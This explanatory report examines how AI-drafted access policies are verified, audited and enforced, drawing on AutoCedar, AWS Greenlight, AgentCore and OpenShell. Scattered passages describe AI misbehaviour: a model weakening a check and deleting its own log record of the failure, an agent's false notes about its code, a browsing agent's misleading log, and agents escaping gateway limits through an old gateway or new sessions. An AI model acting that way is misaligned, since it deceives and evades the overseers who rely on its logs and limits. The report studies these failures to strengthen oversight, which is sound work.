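A user study of PolicySummarizer measured whether people found the right answer in two tasks. In one, they had to find a broad permission hidden among restrictive ones. In the other, they compared two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. The 41 participants, all graduate students or software engineers, first worked from the policies' code and then repeated the tasks with PolicySummarizer.

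| Question | Correct from the code | Correct with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which resources does the policy allow? | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Name an allowed path outside the reports folder | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| Which paths did the change add? | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| Which paths did the change remove? | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

The improvement on the second question could be due to chance. Everyone saw the code first, so practice may explain part of the other gains, but the researchers estimate that practice alone would have produced at most 33 correct answers on any of those questions. The answer to both questions about the change was "none", which an equivalence check could have shown without a summary. Even so, more than half of the participants saw nonexistent changes when they read the code, while few did with the summary.

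### Do people approve whatever reads well?

All of these methods rely on people to reject incorrect text, but a fluent explanation may persuade them to accept it. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites earlier evidence that explanations make people rely more on AI recommendations, even when those explanations are wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with science and mathematics problems that most participants could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a model, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each kind of explanation. The wrong-answer figures below are calculated from the paper's published accuracy rates.

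| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and the model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| The answer and a summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

One-sided arguments made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, which supports the objection. But they still had some use, because they raised acceptance of right answers more. Arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. In that group, 40.9 percent of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 47.3 percent among participants who saw no explanation. The groups were small, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

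The finance director is in a similar position to these participants if she has to decide whether "B or N" correctly translates a sentence about business hours, because she may have no way to check the formula except the explanation beside it. But she doesn't need an explanation to say whether a manager may issue a payment at midnight, because her decision determines the right answer.

When a reviewer has to approve a written condition, the tool could also show an argument against it. If the reviewer had just approved "the user is the producer" for the album, the tool might show "This condition also lets people who produced other albums download these tracks." That would give the reviewer a specific reason to reconsider.

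## What should the audit trail record, and does it help reviewers?

An audit trail links each rule to its source, checks, changes and approvals. People often need this information long after someone approved the rule. Suppose a security engineer at the album-sharing app finds a rule that lets any producer download any track, and nobody remembers why it is there. The engineer needs to know which sentence in the requirements the rule was meant to implement, how someone interpreted that sentence, and who accepted the interpretation. Without an audit trail, the engineer has to reread the requirements and the whole policy, and may still remove access that the company wanted to give.

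| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Source sentence and document version | What was the rule meant to do? |
| Assumptions added to the sentence | How did someone settle what the sentence left open? |
| Model and prompt versions | Which other policies might have the same fault? |
| Schema | Which facts could the rule use? |
| Specification | What did the solver compare the policy with? |
| Solver version, settings and queries | Can someone repeat the check? |
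| Counterexamples and rejected drafts | What went wrong earlier, and which change fixed it? |
| Each approval, its author and the exact text approved | Who accepted what? |
| Fingerprint of the deployed policy | Is the policy in use the one that passed? |

Keeping rejected drafts in the audit trail can prevent a repeated mistake. In the payment example, one failed attempt deleted the whole exception for the corporate network. An engineer who later wants to simplify the policy might try the same change. The saved counterexample, in which a manager cannot pay an unapproved invoice at noon, shows why the exception is there.

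### One rule from sentence to deployment

The producer's download rule shows what a full record might look like. All but the last two entries come from the details Vatsa and colleagues published of AutoCedar's run on the album. The last two are fictional because that run ended before deployment.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | "The producer may also download any track", tagged `src.album_sharing.downloading_tracks.p0004.l7` |
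| Interpretation | Being the producer is a separate way to qualify, the embargo still applies, and the document lists every permitted case |
| Schema | Each user has a yes-or-no field, `isProducer` |
| Condition | `principal.isProducer` |
| Author and reviewer | Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote the condition, and a language model approved it |
| Specification | Floor: producer and not under embargo. Ceiling: (band member or producer) and not under embargo |
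| Rule | Permit a download when `principal.isProducer` is true. A separate rule forbids downloads under embargo |
| Result | The first draft passed all seven checks: three floors, two ceilings and two searches for runtime errors |
| Rejected draft | A version without the embargo rule, made by hand. Counterexample: the producer downloads a track under embargo |
| Release approval | The app's owner approves the policy with fingerprint `7c1e` on 3 March |
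| Deployment | The release system loads the policy with fingerprint `7c1e` on 4 March |

The schema entry shows that the condition admits any producer because the schema has no field for who produced which album. An engineer who saw only the deployed rule couldn't tell whether the company had decided to admit every producer.

### AutoCedar's log of intent

Vatsa and colleagues call AutoCedar's version of this record the log of intent. Each sentence of the requirements document has a source tag built from its headings, position and line number. A program creates the tags without a model, so the same document always gets the same tags. Every later piece cites the tags of the sentences it is based on, so a reader can trace a sentence to its condition, then to the floors and ceilings, and then to the rules that cover it.

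These links limit how much work a correction causes. Suppose a reviewer decides that only the producer of this album should have access:

1. The reviewer files a finding that names the producer condition.
2. AutoCedar withdraws the approval of that condition and sends its sentence back to the model.
3. The model proposes a new condition, which needs a schema field for each album's producer. The reviewer has to approve both.
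4. The conditions for band members, fans and the embargo keep their approvals.
5. AutoCedar recalculates the whole verification plan, and a new policy has to pass all of it.

AutoCedar therefore reuses old approvals but not old solver results. One condition can affect several checks. For example, the embargo condition is part of both download floors, so correcting it would change both, even though the band and producer conditions kept their approvals.

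The method depends on a finding that lists every faulty condition. In the same run, the condition for fans checks only `principal.isFan` and whether the track is out, not whose fan the user is. That may be fine for an app with one musician. If the app later hosts several, the fan condition will have the same fault as the producer condition, but a finding about the producer condition would leave the fan condition approved.

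AutoCedar can currently resume a run only on the document it first indexed, so if the company changes its requirements, the change has to enter the log as a finding about the old text. A rule may then cite a sentence that no longer states what the company wants.

Vatsa and colleagues also warn that the trail can help an auditor but doesn't prove where a rule came from. The model writes the final policy as a whole, and AutoCedar adds the links between sentences and rules afterwards. So a link shows which rule covers a sentence, but it doesn't show what led the model to write that rule.

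### Entries that an auditor can rerun

An auditor can check some entries without trusting whoever wrote them. If the trail contains the policy, schema and specification, anyone can rerun the solver's query and detect a false "pass" in the log. The auditor also needs the solver's version and time limit, because a hard query might end in "unknown" on a slower computer.

Other entries have to be believed, at least in part:

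| Entry | How an auditor can check it | What the auditor still has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Solver's verdict | Run the saved query again | That the solver is correct |
| Counterexample | Send the request to the authorisation engine | That such a request could really occur |
| Model's draft | Compare it with the model provider's stored copy, if there is one | That the provider's copy is accurate |
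| Approval | Compare it with the review system's own log | That the reviewer understood the text |
| Model's stated reason | Test any factual claim in it | That the reason influenced the draft |

Suppose the log contains a model-generated explanation that the rule treats the producer as a separate case because of the word "also". Rerunning the model might produce a different draft or explanation. Even an identical explanation would not show why the model wrote the rule.

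Such notes can still suggest what to test. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, describe a coding agent that added a new way of converting data in a Python library. The agent wrote in its notes that developers' custom conversion functions would still work. A reviewing model tested this claim with a custom function that should have returned 999. The new code returned 1, which showed that the claim was false and that the code had bypassed the function.

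An audit trail should label each entry with the program or person that wrote it, because readers are poor at telling an agent's own claims from other evidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of coding agents' runs and asked them what had happened and which passages supported their answers. The models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

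### Who should write the log

A model that can edit its own log can hide how it reached a passing result. It might fail a check against one ceiling, propose a weaker ceiling, pass, and then delete the record of the failure. A routine clean-up of old files would have the same effect, so the deletion need not be deliberate. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite.

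The risk is greater when an agent proposes changes to the rules that restrict it. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents in isolated environments, lets an agent that runs into a restriction suggest a policy update, but a person makes the final decision. OpenShell enforces the policy outside the agent and records every request it allows or denies.

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or remove them. Linking the entries with hashes makes it possible to detect a change if someone gets around that restriction. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and practically any change to the data produces a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that calculates the fingerprint of entry i as

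hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, content of entry i)

H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in entry 6. To hide the edit, they must recalculate every later fingerprint, which they can do if they have full control of the log. Operators therefore need to store a copy of the latest fingerprint where that person cannot change it. They can also use the copy to detect whether someone has cut off the end of the log, because the shorter chain would have no broken links.

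Another protection is to include a secret key in the calculation. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which this check detected all 500 alterations, including edits, deletions, reordered entries and forged fingerprints. But the test assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key. If the policy-writing model could use it, it could produce false entries that pass the check, so a separate program should hold the key.

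Audit logs can also contain personal data that a company later has to delete. The design in *aiAuthZ* calculates fingerprints from a digest of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the content and keep the chain intact.

### Entries that were never written

Hashes protect only what is in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents. The log guarantees that recorded events stay unchanged, but the paper explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event is recorded.

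Dai and colleagues altered a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the model's tools and writes the log. In 14 runs the altered harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the log was false from the start.

They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies rejected for this or one other reason were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete.

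To remedy this, a separate program kept a second log by watching both the traffic between the harness and the model and the processes the harness started. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before those runs began. They also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the second log exactly.

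For an AI-written policy, this suggests that the solver, the review system and the deployment system should each write their own entries. If the solver's log contains twelve queries and the audit trail contains nine, an auditor knows that three are missing.

Approvals need the same treatment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the company's authorisation server had no approval covering that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the company's policy. Likewise, an approval of a policy condition should include the fingerprint of the condition's exact text. Otherwise someone could attach an approval of "the producer of this album" to a condition that admits any producer.

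Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim of this kind until it names the policy, the period or actions covered, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. For example, the claim "a person approved every condition in version 3" is false if the review system's log is complete and has no approval for one of the conditions. If part of the log has been lost, a missing approval doesn't show that nobody gave one, so the claim remains undecided.

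### Do trails improve review?

A well-designed display helps people understand what an agent did. In an experiment in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people reviewed recorded runs of a coding agent and answered questions about what had happened, where an error was and what had caused it. They answered 95 percent of the questions correctly with a visual display of the run and 76 percent with the tool's ordinary log.

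It's harder to show that an audit trail helps people decide whether a result is right. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of a web-browsing agent. In the first, one participant asked the agent to add side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two.

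In the second study, people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The third study tested a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident the agent was right.

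The two sets of results are compatible, because the coding questions were about the run itself, while the browser tasks required judging the outcome. A policy reviewer has both kinds of task. The reviewer can quickly see from a trail that the producer rule came from the fourth paragraph, but still has to decide whether the rule matches that paragraph's meaning. A clear record of sources and passed checks might even make a wrong rule more convincing.

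People also struggle to spot false records. Dai and colleagues had 20 people read agent records, some of which contained one careful alteration. Three people read each record, and the majority flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the genuine ones as altered. The best language model did only somewhat better, at 49 and 5 percent. A program should therefore compare the logs.

Language models that review code benefit from records, especially well-organised ones. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review 339 pieces of AI-written code and counted how many known problems it found. The same model also drew up the list of known problems by comparing the code with reference solutions, which it could not see during the reviews.

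| What the reviewing model received besides the code | Known problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
| The full record of how the agent wrote the code | 25.9% |
| The messages only, without tool calls and results | 29.0% |
| The full record, which it first turned into questions linked to specific events | 30.4% |

When the model had the full record without further organisation, it opened only about 10 percent of the text. The linked questions worked better, but that method also told the model to run focused tests and examine the code separately, so the links may not explain the whole gain. In one set of reviews, both methods found the same 71 problems, the linked questions found another 58, and reviewing the code alone found another 28 that the linked questions missed. Reviewers should probably look at what a policy allows before reading how it was developed.

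None of these experiments used access policies. Vatsa and colleagues have not tested whether the log of intent helps a reader find a wrong rule, so the argument for the log relies on evidence from other kinds of work.

### Approval without close review

An audit trail can record an approval from someone who barely looked at the action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of AI coding agents about reviewing code and approving actions, such as running a command or reading a secret file. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent (64 of 105) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67 percent (65 of 97) of everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance.

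Among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits, and its sample was not meant to represent all developers. Approving a command in the middle of a task also differs from approving an access rule that may last for years. Still, the survey suggests that companies shouldn't assume their careful code reviewers will be equally careful when approving a tool's actions. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny.

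Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that people's scrutiny varied with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

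AutoCedar's small conditions are easy to read one at a time, but a long document can produce dozens of them. If only the affected approvals are withdrawn after a correction, reviewers don't have to approve the rest again, which may help them concentrate. Zhao suggests reducing the number of prompts another way, by letting a person approve a clearly limited batch at once.

The log could include what was on the reviewer's screen and for how long. Forty approvals in two minutes would be a warning sign, although a slow approval doesn't prove the reviewer was paying attention. A company could learn more by occasionally adding a condition it knows to be wrong and counting how often reviewers reject it.

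### Logging and oversight duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ...". Article 14, as Zhao summarises it, requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, amended the Act's timetable because technical standards and national supervision were running late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles.

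| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | Lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |

The examples come from SCL's legal news report *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also gives both dates. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first date on its page *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

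A model isn't high-risk just because it writes access rules. One that drafts rules for a photo-sharing app would probably fall outside both groups, but an agent that screens job applicants could fall within the first. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components. The amending regulation narrows that term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and excludes those that only provide convenience or assist users.

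Zhao points out that Article 12, even where it applies, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company could log every decision made under its policy and still have no record of who approved the rules. Two logging standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, may give more detailed guidance, but neither was final in September 2026.

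## What do commercial services prove, and what can fail after a policy has passed?

Companies can now buy the drafting, checking and enforcement of rules for AI agents as a single service. AWS announced one such service, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026, now in preview, a trial stage before general release. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports AWS's claim that automated reasoning, the field that solvers belong to, can prove or disprove a statement with complete certainty. A customer still has to find out which statements the service proves and who chose them.

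### How Greenlight turns documents into rules

Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, sets out how the service works:

1. Greenlight denies the agent access to every tool and network destination, and the customer's staff choose which connections to open.
2. Staff select material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
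3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. Staff look at the scenarios and recorded calls that a proposed change would block, then decide whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AWS's AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source program that isolates agents. Enforcement happens outside the agent, which cannot change the rules.
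6. Staff can later supply records of the agent's recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updated rules for them to approve.

Frank Dickson, principal analyst at Dickson Research, explains in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that the solver searches for unapproved paths by considering every order in which the agent could call its tools, rather than checking one request at a time. An agent with five tools can make ten calls in 5^10 different sequences, or nearly ten million, before counting the values it passes with each call. The solver also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email to outside addresses could leak the records, although a reviewer might approve either permission alone.

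The preview of blocked calls should help staff find rules that are too strict, but it is probably less useful for finding rules that are too loose. For example, a new rule that lets managers issue payments at midnight blocks nothing, and the log may not contain a midnight payment for staff to notice.

### AgentCore Policy and OpenShell

AWS's older service, AgentCore Policy, checks Cedar policies, whether written by hand or translated by a model, for patterns that would be suspicious in almost any policy. AWS's *Policy create and update* says that when a customer adds a policy directly, the analysis also covers how it interacts with existing policies.

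In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule completely overrides the first. The analysis detects the conflict, but someone has to decide which rule the company wants. By default, a policy with such a finding fails to load, though AWS offers a setting that ignores all findings.

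The analysis can also compare a policy with its previous version. In another of AWS's examples, customers get a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited editions. A developer narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The analysis classifies the new policy as more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the company meant to give more discounts.

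NVIDIA's OpenShell has a policy prover that analyzes changes to an agent's permissions. This suits OpenShell, where an agent can propose changes to its own policy. Reviewing what a change would add is easier than rereading the whole policy. But if the agent already had too much access, that access would not appear as an addition.

| | Greenlight | AgentCore Policy | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | A model, from material that staff select | A person or a model | The agent can propose changes |
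| Who writes the property | AWS supplies the check for conflicts, and staff set the approved access | AWS supplies generic checks | The existing permissions serve as the baseline |
| What the analysis can establish | Whether rules conflict, and whether any order of calls leads outside the approved access | Whether rules can apply, whether they conflict, and whether a new version allows more | How a change affects the agent's permissions |
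| Who approves | The customer's staff | The customer's staff | A person |

### Claims and measurements

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, introduced Greenlight with a calculation. An agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps, he said, has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps, as reported by Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. The exact figure is slightly higher:

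0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. It illustrates the problem but does not measure any real agent.

Preethi C N, AWS's director of AgentCore, told Millward that Greenlight gives "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement". The claim is about how reliably the service applies a rule. If a model drafts a refund limit of $2,500 when the company meant $250, a service that enforces the limit perfectly will still allow every $2,000 refund.

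AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) gives an accuracy figure for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's answers with a formal rulebook. The figure is "up to 99%" for detecting correct answers. That is a maximum, and it does not measure how often a drafted rule matches its source document. AWS gives no figure for AgentCore Policy, but says that feedback from Cedar's tools significantly improves the accuracy of drafts.

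Neither Pogorelec nor CBINEWS reports an error rate for Greenlight, and several of the customers they name are still evaluating it or planning to use it. The nearest published evidence comes from researchers such as Winston and colleagues, who found many loose rules when AWS's Automated Reasoning tool translated an airline's policy.

In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, AWS staff promote Lean proofs about the policy language. These proofs apply equally to good and bad policies.

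### A bank's rules, translated

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a bank's customer-service agent. The agent can verify a caller's identity, transfer money between the customer's accounts, issue refunds, open disputes and ask a supervisor for approval. A model translates the bank's existing written rules for human staff into Dogwood, AWS's language for history-based rules.

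The service first splits the document into single rules and sets aside any that Dogwood cannot express. Without this step, a model might turn such a rule into a valid policy that enforces something else. For example, Dogwood cannot express a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on public holidays because it has no function for the day of the week and no holiday calendar, so the bank needs a different control. The model translates the remaining rules into policies, with a limited number of retries, and Dogwood's compiler checks the policies' syntax and the names they use.

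AWS tells customers that this validation does not confirm that a policy means what its author intended. The document's owner has to judge that, which can be difficult even for short rules. For example, the bank's document bars transfers unless the caller has passed an identity check for the same account in the past 15 minutes. The model's translation permits transfers after such a check, which meets the document's requirement if no other rule permits transfers.

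The translation lacks an explicit prohibition, so if the bank later adds a rule that permits all transfers under $100, those transfers will go through without an identity check. The model did write a forbid rule for another sentence that requires a supervisor to approve refunds over $500.

### When the facts are wrong

Dickson praises AWS for documenting the assumptions behind each of Greenlight's results. One assumption is that tools accurately report what they did. If the bank's identity check returns "verified" for a caller it never checked, the rule permits the transfer, and the proof is still valid.

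The agent also supplies some of the facts that the policy evaluates. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the model enters the order quantity. If it enters 50 for an order of 5, the rule allows the bulk discount. Only the tool or another check can compare that number with the real order.

Even data that the model cannot alter may be out of date. Suppose a token identifies someone as a finance manager, and that person moves to another department at noon. Until the token expires or the company revokes it, the gateway may keep approving the person's payments. Approvals can also become outdated. The bank's rule for refunds over $500 requires a supervisor's approval from the past 30 minutes. If the supervisor approves a refund at 2:00 and discovers at 2:10 that the claim is fraudulent, the approval will still satisfy the rule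 at 2:20.

Dickson also points out that a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another. The discount rule excludes products of type "limited_edition". If the catalogue lists a product as "limited-edition", the exclusion does not apply and the customer gets the discount. A similar error in a permit condition, such as "platinum" for "Platinum", would deny a discount, and the customer would probably complain. Spelling errors in exclusions are therefore likely to last longer.

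Numbers need the same care. The bank limits refunds to $2,500, but the translated rule compares the refund with 2500 in whatever units the tool uses. If the tool counts in cents, the rule limits refunds to $25.

### Calls that avoid the check

A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it, as AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) makes clear. According to CBINEWS, Greenlight's permission analysis covers the gateway and runtime environment that the customer names. It does not rule out the agent reaching another gateway.

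Suppose the bank still has an old gateway that processes refunds overnight. If the agent has credentials for that gateway, it can issue a $10,000 refund there, and the new gateway's rules won't apply. Greenlight denies network destinations by default, which should help prevent this if the agent's environment enforces the denial.

A translated rule about past actions can also guarantee less than the original. The bank's document limits transfers to $50,000 in any 12 hours, but AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the gateway counts only events within a session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. An agent could therefore transfer $40,000 in one session and another $40,000 an hour later in a new one without breaking the translated rule. According to AWS's guide to translation, no rewording can make a cap apply across sessions.

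Changing such a rule can also reset the count. When a customer adds or updates a history-based rule, AWS ends all open sessions that depend on these rules, and new sessions start with an empty history. If the bank lowers its cap to $30,000 at noon, an agent that transferred $40,000 in the morning can transfer another $30,000 in the afternoon. History-based rules also do not control requests between a gateway and an agent's runtime in a different AWS account or region.

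### Undecided questions and old requirements

Some of Greenlight's checks end without a conclusion. Suppose the bank asks whether any sequence of calls could lead to a transfer without an identity check, and the solver runs out of time. If the bank's release software stops only policies with a proven fault, it will deploy this policy, even though nobody has ruled out such a transfer.

A proof also remains valid after the company's requirements change. If the bank lowers its maximum refund from $2,500 to $1,000 but nobody updates the policy, the agent can keep issuing $2,000 refunds, and every check will still pass. Wheatley writes that companies using Greenlight will have to test each rule only once, but that holds only while the rule, the tools and the requirement stay the same. Greenlight can propose updates from recent activity, but a log of $2,000 refunds contains no sign that the bank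 has lowered its limit.

### Is the rulebook right?

In IEEE Spectrum, the computer scientist André Platzer objected that one can never be sure a translation from English into logic is correct. AWS largely accepts this by leaving the final judgment to the document's owner. To make the English clearer before translation, it advises customers to state whether a rule counts attempts or successes, what period it covers, and whom or what it applies to. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three for each caller or three for each account.

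This advice helps only with ambiguities that someone notices, so Platzer's objection still holds. The objection is an argument against being certain that a translation is correct, but a company can't learn from it how often translations are wrong. Reviewers can still find errors by judging specific requests, such as a fourth transfer by the same caller from a different account.

Dickson says mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not right, a criticism that would apply even if every translation were perfect. He points out that most companies' policies are in binders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions nobody wrote down. Greenlight can draft rules from logs, which may reveal some of those exceptions, but nobody can tell from a log alone whether an unusual refund was an accepted exception or a mistake.

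In the same article, Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Info-Tech, says that finance staff can set a limit on refunds, but an instruction to use good judgment with an upset customer needs a person to interpret it. AWS's translation service sets aside such instructions because they contain no condition a gateway could check. Bellamkonda also asks what Greenlight does when an agent tries something no rule covers. Greenlight denies access to any tool that staff have not opened, but an unforeseen use of an open tool is a harder case.

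Dickson recommends giving every rule a named owner and personally confirming each assumption behind a "verified" result. Until the rules have earned trust, he would keep a person involved in any action the company cannot undo. He also suggests running new rules in log-only mode first, and AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* gives the same advice for AgentCore's generated policies. In this mode, the gateway records what a policy would have decided but does not enforce it. Staff should read the calls the policy would have allowed as well as those it would have blocked, because a wrong grant would appear among the allowed calls.
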